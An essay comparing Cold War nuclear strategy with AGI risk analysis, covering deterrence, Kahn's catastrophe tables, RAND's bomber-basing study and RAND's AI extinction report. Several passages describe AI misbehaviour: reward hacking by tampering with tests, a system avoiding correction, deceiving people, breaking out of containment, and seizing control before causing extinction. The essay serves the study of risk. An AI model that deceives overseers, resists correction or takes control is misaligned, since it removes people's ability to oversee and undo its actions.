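# Cold War nuclear strategy as a template for thinking about AGI risk

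## What Cold War strategists did and what AI analysts have borrowed

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states use nuclear weapons, make threats with them, and avoid fighting with them. Most of its basic ideas date from between 1945 and the early 1960s, when a small group of civilian analysts in the United States, many at the RAND Corporation, tried to reason about a war that nobody had fought. Security analysts now apply those ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. They see a similar problem because AGI might upset the balance between great powers or do irreversible harm, and governments must decide what to do about it before anyone has seen it at work. They disagree about how much of the older thinking fits.

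### A war nobody had fought

The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, were against a country that had no nuclear weapons and was already losing. Strategists could learn from them what one bomb did to one city, but almost nothing about a war in which both sides had the bomb, which was the war they had to think about after the Soviet test of 1949. Hydrogen bombs then made it possible to destroy a whole society in a day. In RAND's *Deterrence -- From Cold War to Long War* (2008), Austin Long credits the strategist Bernard Brodie with setting the tone in 1946. Brodie wrote that the military establishment had until then existed to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

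Governments could not wait for better evidence, because they had to choose years ahead which bombers and missiles to buy, where to put them and who could order their use. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, called these matters "wildly uncertain" and reported that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. The errors were almost always optimistic. Experts outside government also misjudged the technology. In 1956 the British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had worked on military operations research during the war, thought it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later, Wohlstetter noted, it was widely known that such missiles would carry one, and much of Blackett's confidence in a stable balance had rested on that mistake.

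Much of this thinking was done at RAND. General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the US Army Air Forces wanted to keep the country's scientists available to the military after the war. He and others persuaded the Douglas Aircraft Company to set up Project RAND, which became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. Its client in the 1950s was the Air Force. In 1961 a number of its analysts joined the Kennedy administration and began making the policy they had advised on.

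Three of RAND's people matter most here. Herman Kahn, who later founded the Hudson Institute, wrote the bestselling *On Thermonuclear War*, which worked through how a nuclear war might begin, proceed and end. In *In Defense of Thinking*, Kahn (1962) listed questions such as how likely an accidental war was, what conditions would be like after an attack had levelled fifty American cities, and how many million lives a president would risk by standing firm in a crisis. Albert Wohlstetter, who came to RAND as a consultant to its mathematics department, studied where the United States should base its bombers and concluded that the force was much easier to destroy than the military supposed. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and former member of RAND's senior staff, used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to treat a crisis as a kind of bargaining between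 enemies who both want to avoid the worst. Schelling (1960) complained that analysts kept quiet about how a war might come about and left novelists to supply the scenarios.

### Deterrence, and the ability to strike second

To deter someone is to prevent an act by making the actor expect it to fail or to bring more harm than it is worth. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. A submarine that can launch missiles at an attacker's cities makes an attack ruinous, even though it can't stop the attack itself. Deterrence by denial makes the enemy expect to fail. If interceptors guard a missile field well enough, an enemy has no reason to fire at it. Long remarks that nuclear weapons, especially intercontinental missiles, made denial look unpromising for most of the Cold War, so punishment dominated the theory.

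To deter an attack, a state needs the means to carry out its threat and must convince the enemy that it would. A threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own territory is easy to believe. It was far harder for the United States to convince Moscow that it would start a nuclear war over Berlin once Soviet missiles could reach Washington, and strategists spent much of their effort on this problem of extended deterrence. Schelling added a condition that people often forget. The enemy must also believe that he won't be punished if he holds back, since otherwise he gains nothing by complying.

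Wohlstetter's essay attacked a belief common in the 1950s, that deterrence followed more or less automatically once both sides had the bomb. His argument relied on the difference between a first strike, an attack meant to disarm the enemy, and a second strike, the retaliation by whatever forces survive. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. Wohlstetter answered that even if the bombers were spread over ten sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, each would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

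Surviving an attack was only one of six things a retaliatory force had to do. It also had to run safely and affordably through years of peace, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker could study these steps in advance, exploit the weakest, and choose when to strike. Many Americans believed that a third of the bomber force was always in the air and ready for combat, but Wohlstetter worked out from congressional testimony that the average bomber flew about four percent of the time, sometimes without bombs.

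When both sides have a second strike, meaning they can retaliate after a nuclear attack, each can expect destruction if it attacks. This condition is called mutual assured destruction. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call the avoidance of total war between the superpowers one of the great successes of the twentieth century and treat nuclear deterrence as central to it. Military planners, however, never quite settled for mutual assured destruction. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) points out, they kept considering counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.

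### Stability, and two reasons to attack first

Schelling argued that when weapons are vulnerable, each side in a crisis may come to fear that the other is about to strike, and may then prefer the risks of going first to the risks of waiting. He did not claim that wars usually begin this way, only that such fear could push an already dangerous quarrel into war. It follows that the world is safer when each side's weapons are well protected, though this sounds perverse at first. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, counts this idea among the most important in Cold War strategy.

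*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) gives the clearest definitions of crisis stability and arms-race stability. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability exists when, over a period of years, neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal out of fear that the other would gain by striking first in a future crisis.

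Soviet war plans of the 1960s illustrate a lack of crisis stability. They depended entirely on striking before an American attack, partly because Soviet planners were convinced that the Americans also intended to strike first, and early American plans did lean heavily that way. Acton illustrates the arms race with Nikita Khrushchev, who had been content with a small long-range force until he learned in early 1962 that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961. The news helped persuade him to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and fear for the survival of his forces seems to have been important in his decision, also in 1962, to authorise a major build-up of long-range missiles. Such steps can look aggressive to the other side even when the motive is defensive, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma.

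Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988, rejected the concept of stability because it seemed to assume that states attack one another mainly through misunderstanding. Acton replies that its advocates never said so. He argues that political conflict brings states to the brink of war, and that stability is about what happens there. His reply seems right on this point, but he concedes a weakness that matters for any attempt to copy the method. Cold War modellers concentrated on silo hardness and missile accuracy, at least partly because they could quantify them, and left out emotion, bad advice and misperception because they could not.

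In RAND's *Striking First* (2006), Karl Mueller and his co-authors distinguish preemptive from preventive attacks, terms that newspapers often use interchangeably. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. It attacks preventively when it faces no immediate threat but expects the balance to shift against it and would rather fight now than later. Their standard case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. No state has yet used nuclear weapons preemptively, though the Soviet plans just described provided for it. For prevention they cite Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one. On these definitions, a state that bombed or sabotaged a rival's AI project years before the project could yield a weapon would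 be acting preventively.

### AGI, misalignment and loss of control

AGI is AI that passes a threshold of breadth and competence, but analysts disagree on exactly where that threshold lies and how soon AI will reach it. In testimony to US senators titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top one percent of human ones (Mitre, 2025). Superintelligence is a further step, to AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

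A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing in their goals line by line. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well on some measure, and the system may learn to satisfy the measure in an unintended way. A program rewarded for passing software tests, for example, might learn to tamper with the tests. In a weak system, this is a nuisance that someone notices and fixes. A very capable system might foresee the fix and work to avoid it, because correction would interfere with its goals.

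Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Misalignment can lead to it, but operators can still switch off a misaligned system if they have noticed the fault and kept the means to do so. People could also lose control gradually, by handing over so many decisions, at such speed, that stopping the system would do more damage than they could accept. Mitre listed loss of control among the contingencies for which the US government should have plans.

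### Danger from rivals and danger from the system

Much writing on AGI fails to separate two dangers. One is conflict between states. If governments believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest for good, a country that is falling behind has a motive to sabotage or attack the one in front, which has reason to hurry and to expect an attack. This could end in war even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. The other danger is harm from the AI system itself. A developer with no rivals, in a world at peace, could still build a system it could not control.

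Three of Mitre's five problems concern rivals: a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy in a single blow; a slower shift in the balance of military and economic power; and the instability of the race itself. The fourth is an AI that becomes an independent actor, able to "break out of the box" and operate across computer networks. The fifth, an AI that coaches amateurs in making dangerous weapons, fits neither category well and has more in common with nuclear proliferation and terrorism.

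In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, defence analyst Iskander Rehman writes that nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also requires controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers. Cold War planners feared that a doomsday device might go off by mistake, but they did not fear that it might have plans of its own.

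The dangers affect each other, since developers who are racing have less time to test what they build. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can keep meaningful agency alongside advanced AI only if they build the institutions for it, which they can do only if competing powers keep the peace long enough. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found an effect in the other direction. In his simplest model of the American and Chinese race, each side's best move is to sabotage the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when he added risks that build up over time, including misalignment and misuse. This result comes from a model and depends on both governments taking the risk seriously.

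Measures against one danger can still leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Secrecy protects a laboratory from foreign spies but also keeps out independent experts who might find a fault in its system. A threat to wreck a rival's data centres may deter the rival from rushing to gain dominance, but it has no effect on a misaligned system at home.

### Four borrowed methods

AI analysts have taken four things from the nuclear age. The first is Kahn's detailed study of catastrophe, in which analysts work through how a disaster would unfold and what people could do at each stage. The second is systems analysis, which came from RAND's study of bomber bases and compares whole strategies by cost and result under uncertainty. The third is the models of deterrence and crisis that Schelling and his colleagues developed. The fourth is accident theory, which came later from sociologists, of whom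 Charles Perrow is the best known. They studied why organisations that run hazardous technology have disasters that nobody intended, and others then applied the question to nuclear weapons.

Deterrence and crisis models deal mainly with rivals, and accident theory deals with the system and the organisation that runs it. The two RAND methods can in principle be applied to either. Analysts borrow from Cold War strategy partly because they have few alternatives. Rehman thinks that no other body of work in strategic studies is as rich as nuclear deterrence theory, and he recommends it to people who think about AI, provided they read it with judgment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilised the superpower rivalry and propose resilience rather than victory in the race. *The Artificial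 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) examines whether the race or the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous, and whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors destructive power.

Analysts disagree about which of the four methods apply to AI, because each relied on conditions that happened to exist during the Cold War. Kahn could start from the measured effects of blast and fallout, and Wohlstetter could count bombers and bases, but nobody has comparable measurements for a misaligned AI. Deterrence needs an identifiable, observable opponent with something to lose, and a rival government fits that description better than software does. Accident theory doesn't need such an opponent, but it came from studies of organisations with long operating records, and AI developers have only a few years of records.

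## The case for analysing an AI catastrophe in detail

By the late 1950s, according to the Hoover Institution, many people assumed that a nuclear war would wipe out mankind, the premise of Nevil Shute's bestselling novel *On the Beach* and the film that followed. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Herman Kahn (1959) reported that he and several colleagues at RAND had reached conclusions that cast serious doubt on this assumption. He thought a thermonuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but still a limited one. He made the argument at full length a year later in *On Thermonuclear War*, which grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter's compendium of Kahn's work, *Herman Kahn* (2010).

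### Why the size of a disaster matters

Kahn thought that refusing to study a catastrophe did nothing to prevent it. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), written for the general public, he compared his critics to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news and then made serious mistakes because nobody told them the truth. He also pointed to Victorian England, where forced prostitution lasted for years after the Continent had largely stamped it out, partly because respectable people could not talk about it. He conceded that if thinking about something bad won't improve it, it is often better not to think about it, and that few of us would gain by dwelling on our own deaths. His case for study therefore depends on people being able to act on the results.

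They could, he argued, because nuclear wars might end in very different ways. *On Thermonuclear War* has a short table of what Kahn called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which pairs numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover:

| Dead | Economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 1 year |
| 5,000,000 | 2 years |
| 10,000,000 | 5 years |
| 20,000,000 | 10 years |
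| 40,000,000 | 20 years |
| 80,000,000 | 50 years |
| 160,000,000 | 100 years |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so in the last row nearly nine in ten of them have died. Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and answered that life would be harder but that most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives. He acknowledged that every row is a horror, but a government that could move the country from the sixth row to the third by building shelters or protecting its forces would save seventy million people. Nicoll's review of the book, *Courtship Doctrine*, concludes that since people can tell the outcomes apart, the United States should choose policies that lead to the least bad ones.

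Kahn believed that the public found it hard in the early 1950s to tell a war with two million dead from one with a hundred million, and had only recently learned to do so. He also thought that believing in certain annihilation was itself harmful, because it led to defeatism, neglect of preparations that seemed pointless, and pressure either to attack first or to give way too easily. Similarly, someone who is sure that AGI will kill everyone may conclude that nothing is worth doing, or that any measure to stop it is justified, including war.

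The table looks more exact than it is. Kahn defended using numbers because, he argued, people cannot communicate even intuitive notions accurately without them. John Wohlstetter quotes his warning that he had scattered words such as "could" and "about" through the text to avoid an appearance of certainty. Kahn's main evidence for recovery was the Soviet Union. It lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War, and the Germans occupied land holding 40 percent of its people and industry, yet it rebuilt in six years. However, it could rebuild from the half of the country that the Germans had not occupied.

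In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, was much less confident than Kahn about recovery. Its report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, listed the speed of recovery, and even whether recovery was possible, among the questions that "seem to be beyond calculation". Even the harvest might depend on the month of the attack, because fallout could kill young plants but would do mostly indirect damage to farming in January. The agency did think that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, but they would also have to organise themselves, and people from the countryside would be more likely to survive than people from the cities. Kahn had based his estimates of deaths on weapons tests, but he had much less evidence for how many years recovery would take.

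He also missed nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, which scientists did not model until the early 1980s, some twenty years after his book. A careful description of a catastrophe can leave out one of its main causes, and readers cannot detect the omission from the quality of the rest. AI analysts are more likely to miss a cause in this way because they have no equivalent of weapons tests to draw on.

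### The moral objection

James Newman reviewed Kahn's book in *Scientific American* in March 1961 and called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Angry critics like Newman objected that calm analysis makes war more thinkable. They thought a writer who discusses tens of millions of deaths in the tone of an engineer, then moves on to the economic recovery, encourages leaders to see nuclear war as one policy among others.

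Kahn responded to objections of this kind in 1962. He wrote that nobody reminds a surgeon during an operation that the patient has a wife and children, or expects a surgery textbook to caption its pictures with expressions of regret. When critics complained of RAND's icy rationality, he was tempted to ask, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" Some said that rational analysis was useless because irrational people would make the decisions. He replied that an engineer designing a safety system for an insane asylum allows for the inmates' irrationality without letting them design it. On the analysts' motives, he argued that even a man who loved war might do useful work by studying it.

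Others accepted that someone had to study nuclear war but wanted the work kept secret. One critic imagined a parent who could save only one of two children from a burning house, and argued that the parent would gain nothing by agonising over the choice beforehand, least of all in front of the children. Kahn answered that a nation differs from the parent because its preparations determine what choices it will have. He preferred an informed public because the public would directly or indirectly decide the policy. He accepted that some technical details of weapons had to stay secret, but thought laymen could debate most of the agonising questions without them.

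Opponents of nuclear weapons have also defended detailed description. Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which became a central text of the movement against nuclear arms, introduced its account of a full-scale holocaust with the rule that "in order to discuss something one should first know what it is." Schell and Kahn drew very different conclusions from the same kind of facts, so detailed study does not by itself make a writer comfortable with war.

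Kahn's reply is convincing about the analyst's character and tone, but less so about the effect on leaders, which his own work implies is real. His RAND paper from the same period, *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960), described genetic damage, postwar medical problems and slow recovery as risks that might make decision-makers weigh whether to go to war. If so, an analyst who finds those risks smaller than people feared has removed some of the reasons for holding back. That does not make the finding wrong or justify suppressing it, but an error on the optimistic side could do great harm.

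If a respected institute reports that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, developers may likewise feel freer to take risks that fall short of that. A detailed account could also help somebody carry out an attack, which was a lesser worry for Kahn because only governments owned the weapons he described. The three RAND researchers discussed below wrote about biological weapons, but readers can learn whether an attack is possible without learning how to carry one out. Another objection, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes, is that governments should deal with more urgent harms from AI first. This is a reason to limit the time and money spent studying catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the study is wrong in itself.

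### Could an AI kill everyone?

Public discussion of AI has the fault Kahn complained of, since one word covers disasters of very different sizes. Researchers and executives exchange estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out such odds. Some people who quote them mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both say ten percent may be making different predictions.

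In 2025 three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, tried something closer to Kahn's method in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100, which often fall between 0 and 10 percent, were of much use to policymakers, so they decided to work out in detail how an AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, which had attacked Kahn's book in 1961.

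The RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The researchers chose this form because a single conclusive scenario would disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society. They also considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, which spared them a dispute about the goals of systems that do not exist yet. Military planners often treat rivals the same way, since intentions can change faster than arsenals.

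The team looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer wrote that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

The RAND researchers were less sure about pathogens. If a few thousand survivors are enough to revive the species, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would fall far short of extinction, since it would leave more than 800,000 people alive. One that killed 99.9999 percent would still leave about 8,000. The researchers could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and would not rule it out, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer's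 own article is a little firmer and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In both accounts, the main obstacle for the AI is that some communities would isolate themselves, and it would have to reach them afterwards.

Deliberate heating of the planet was the most difficult case for the report's hypothesis. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and the team concluded that mass-producing them could make the earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, although it adds that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in it. The physical danger is real for any actor that could run an enormous industrial programme without being caught, but the case that an AI could do so is much weaker, so the hypothesis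 narrowly survives.

Vermeer and his colleagues listed four things an AI would need in any of the scenarios. It would need the objective of causing extinction. It would have to gain control of physical systems such as weapons or factories, and to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without human maintainers, because after most people had died nobody would be left to run the power stations it depended on. They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, though they thought someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The list is useful in the way Kahn wanted such work to be, because governments can watch for progress on each item and sometimes slow it.

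The first item is less secure than the others because it assumes an answer to a question the team had set aside, whether an AI would try. Vermeer stresses that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and this seems right for the three mechanisms. But people have wiped out many species unintentionally by taking over their habitat, and a powerful AI might likewise destroy what humans need to live while pursuing some other aim.

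The report also concedes that testing the mechanisms separately may make extinction look harder than it is. A determined actor might combine methods, so that a less deadly pathogen would be enough if followed by nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres. Survivors of one disaster would also be more vulnerable to the next. The review article *Extinction of the human species* observes that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now, and a population of a few thousand would face such events with almost no reserves.

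Vermeer rejects a shutdown of AI development, arguing that people value its benefits highly and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone. But his case against a shutdown does not follow from the study, because weighing the benefits against the risk requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and the team chose not to estimate that.

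### An AI that takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, made the main objection to the study. It argued that the team had looked for ways to kill eight billion people outright, when extinction is more likely to follow from loss of control. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone they intend to rule. They show enough strength and disable enough of the resistance to make the rest give up. The Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed roughly 1,150 people. An AI that had won control in this way could later cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time.

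If this is right, most of the obstacles RAND found would matter much less, because they arise from the need to act quickly and in secret against a working civilisation. An AI already in control would not need to hide a factory from inspectors, since the inspectors would answer to it, and it could take its time reaching remote communities. It could also rely on human maintainers at first. Dutch railwaymen kept the trains running under German occupation until the strike of September 1944, and people under an AI's control might likewise keep the power stations running while the AI built machines to replace them.

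Another part of the objection is that an advanced AI has no reason to limit itself to three mechanisms that human researchers happened to think of. This part is weaker, because it would apply to any analysis. Nobody can list the methods of something much cleverer than themselves, and if that were a reason to stop analysing, people would have only their intuitions.

The objection also moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. The Germans had an army at the Dutch border, and the Dutch knew who they were surrendering to and could expect most of their people to survive. An AI would have to make itself feared in a world with nine nuclear-armed states, some of which might fight, and to do that it would need several of the capabilities on RAND's list. How it might get that far most needs Kahn's kind of treatment, with each step described and the opportunities to interrupt it marked. RAND's team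 didn't attempt this, and the objection doesn't provide it either. The report holds up well as a study of three ways to kill everyone, but Vermeer's more general statement that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all goes further than those three cases can support.

### Outcomes short of extinction

Kahn's table assumes that the war ends, that some people survive, and that the survivors go back to running their own affairs. How useful it is for AI depends on which of these assumptions hold in each kind of disaster.

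In a contained AI incident, somebody notices the failure, switches the system off and repairs what can be repaired. In 2026 RAND collected examples, including AI agents that wiped out companies' codebases, systems that made false accusations against people, and chatbots that gave users harmful advice. It also cited a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The incidents RAND collected are far smaller than the disaster in the first row of Kahn's table, but they matter to anyone who wants to copy his method because they are the nearest thing AI analysts have to test data. They may be a poor guide to larger disasters, though, if a more capable system learns to avoid being noticed.

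The next case is a badly damaged society, perhaps after an epidemic that someone engineered with an AI's help, or after a long power grid failure. RAND's 2024 assessment of global threats, which a 2022 US law called for, covers such cases. As New Space Economy explains, it separates catastrophic risks, which could significantly harm civilisation worldwide, from existential risks, which could lead to extinction. Kahn's two columns work fairly well for the first kind, because analysts can estimate deaths and argue about years of recovery, much as they did over nuclear war.

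One large difference is that after a nuclear war only the effects of the missiles remain, whereas a misaligned AI might still be running after a catastrophe, perhaps on computers that nobody has found. In the Office of Technology Assessment's analysis, recovery from nuclear war depended on whether the survivors could organise themselves. An active AI might interfere with this by disrupting communications or spreading false information. Recovery would not begin until people had stopped it.

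The last case before extinction is permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer correct or remove the AI systems that govern them. Kahn's table does not capture this loss. Perhaps nobody has died, and the economy may be growing faster than ever, so the table would show no deaths and no years of recovery. By that measure disempowerment is better than losing two million people and recovering in a year, though many people who worry about AI count it among the worst possible outcomes.

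People would survive disempowerment in the biological sense, at least for a time. Kahn meant more than that by survival. His survivors would rebuild factories and choose governments, and their grandchildren might live as well as anyone had before the war. A disempowered humanity could do that only if the AI allowed it, and would survive only as long as the system found people useful or harmless. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) criticised a survey on human resilience for seeming to presuppose that humans would still exist. A similar complaint applies to resilience under disempowerment, because resilience means recovering, and these people would have no way to begin.

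Much depends on whether an AI system's control would be permanent. Human tyrannies have ended because rulers died, quarrelled with one another or lost wars to outsiders, and foreign armies ended the occupation of the Netherlands. An AI system might not die, and if it controlled the whole world there would be no outsiders to defeat it. But nobody knows whether such control would be stable. Rival AI systems might fight one another, or a system might fail in ways that gave people a chance to regain control. An analyst in Kahn's tradition would want to know which forms of control people could still escape after one year or fifty, and what they would need to have kept to do so.

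A scale for AI would therefore need a third column, beside deaths and years, for whether people can still undo what has happened. A country that had lost ten million people but kept its institutions might then rank as better off than one that had lost nobody but could no longer switch the system off. Some people would reject this ranking if the AI kept the peace and everyone had enough to eat. Whether they were right would depend on how the system later treated people, who would have no say in it.

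## The case for comparing whole strategies and rehearsing crises

Knowing how a disaster might unfold does not tell a government which policy to adopt. A measure that makes one outcome less likely may use up the money for everything else, or provoke an enemy into something worse. RAND's analysts dealt with this problem through systems analysis, which compared whole strategies. Its best-known example is the study of bomber bases that Albert Wohlstetter led in the early 1950s.

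### Where to put the bombers

In the summer of 1951, the US Air Force's headquarters, the Air Staff, asked RAND how to choose and build overseas airfields economically. The Air Force was already building them for the Strategic Air Command, which ran its long-range bombers. Wohlstetter and three colleagues replaced this question with a wider one. A cheap airfield would be a poor bargain if its bombers could not reach their targets, or if Soviet aircraft destroyed them before they took off. The team therefore looked for the arrangement of bases that would give the whole force the most striking power for the money while under enemy attack. RAND could do this because its founders believed in giving it "maximum freedom to set and pursue research goals", as RAND (1996) recalled in a collection of anniversary essays.

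Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, judged each base by four distances: to the targets, to the best points for entering Soviet defences, to its supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base close to its targets was also close to the enemy. The B-47, which made up most of the force, could fly to a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. American bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force's plan for 1956 was to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s at home in peacetime and send nearly all of them overseas once war began. The team compared four ways of running the force in wartime:

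| System | Where the bombers operate in wartime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward bases | Overseas, near the Soviet Union | Short flights, but heavy losses on the ground |
| Intermediate bases | Overseas, farther back | Longer flights and little extra safety; the worst of the four |
| Air refuelling | From the United States, with tanker aircraft | Safer bombers, but tankers take most of the budget |
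| Ground refuelling | From the United States, with brief stops at overseas airfields | The most targets destroyed for the money |

In most of the comparisons, the objective was to destroy a given share of a set of Soviet industrial targets, for example 80 percent. The team counted every cost that depended on the choice of base, including tankers, fuel stocks, air defences and the bombers each system would lose. With tankers, a B-47 force cost three times as much to operate at 3,600 nautical miles as at its unrefuelled range, and ten times as much at 5,200, because each extra tanker added less distance than the one before. An overseas refuelling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, not counting the cost of defending the base.

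The analysts modelled a bombing campaign on paper. They traced the bombers' routes, estimated their losses to Soviet fighters, and assumed that the Soviet Union would bomb American bases and rearrange its defences to counter each American system. In one calculation, a massed strike with 120 atomic bombs on the bases in the United States destroyed 75 to 85 percent of the Air Force's medium bombers. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss fell below 20 percent, but most overseas bases would have too little warning for this.

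The team also needed a criterion for comparing results, and mainly used the cost of destroying a fixed set of targets. By that measure, an air-refuelled campaign cost 3.2 times as much as a ground-refuelled one. Another of their calculations shows how the choice of criterion can change a decision. Extra radar, interceptors and shelters at the forward bases raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 percent but cut the cost per bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent, so a planner would have paid for these defences only if he counted the survivors.

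Finally, the team checked whether the ranking held if the Soviet attack was larger than expected. Assuming an attack with 200 bombers and 30 bombs, the forward bases cost more than ground refuelling but less than air refuelling. With 400 bombers and 120 bombs, they cost as much as air refuelling. The cost of ground refuelling hardly changed, because a bomber spent only two or three hours at a refuelling base near the enemy, so most of the extra bombs would have fallen on empty runways.

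Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended that the bombers operate from American bases inside the radar network and use the overseas airfields only to refuel. They also wanted the Air Force to evacuate bombers automatically on radar warning, at a threshold low enough to trigger an evacuation two or three times a year as practice. RAND briefed the findings widely, and by 1954 the Air Force had adopted the refuelling-base idea for some of its medium bombers. The study was not the only reason for the changes in Air Force plans, which the team itself attributed to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile.

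RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a later phase of the same work, concluded that the bombers were still vulnerable and that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent a sizable retaliation. It argued that no single measure, such as buying more bombers, would solve the problem at a feasible cost. Instead, it recommended some fifty measures, which would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the Strategic Air Command and its defence.

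### Five problems for any AGI strategy

RAND began its work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd write that they do not know when or whether AGI will arrive, but think a government that assumes it won't risks being "intellectually bankrupt" if it does. In February 2025 they published a paper on five national security problems, and Mitre drew on it for his Senate testimony.

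The paper calls the five problems wonder weapons, systemic shifts (in the balance of power), empowered nonexperts (amateurs coached by AI), artificial entities (AI systems that act independently) and instability (of the race). Mitre added in his testimony that knowing how to build a dangerous weapon is not the same as building it, and that governments' beliefs about AGI could affect stability as much as its capabilities do.

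Mitre offered the five problems to the senators as a checklist for judging how well the next National Defense Strategy prepared for AGI. Like the wider question in the basing study, the checklist is meant to keep people from judging a policy by a single measure. Someone who cares only about wonder weapons may judge a policy by whether it helps the United States get one first, much as an officer in charge of construction may judge an airfield by its price. Mitre has also stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse.

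If a government encouraged companies to publish their most capable models for anyone to download and modify, the policy would help with systemic shifts. Mitre cites the history of military innovation as evidence that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first, and free models would spread quickly through firms and armed forces. But the policy would worsen the problem of empowered nonexperts, because a malicious user could remove a model's safeguards. It would also make artificial entities harder to deal with, since nobody could recall the copies if a model turned out to be misaligned.

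Publishing the models could reduce or increase the threat from wonder weapons, because defenders could use them to find and repair flaws in their networks and attackers could use them to exploit the same flaws. Publication might reduce instability if rivals no longer feared that one country would keep the technology to itself, or increase it by giving every competitor a better starting point.

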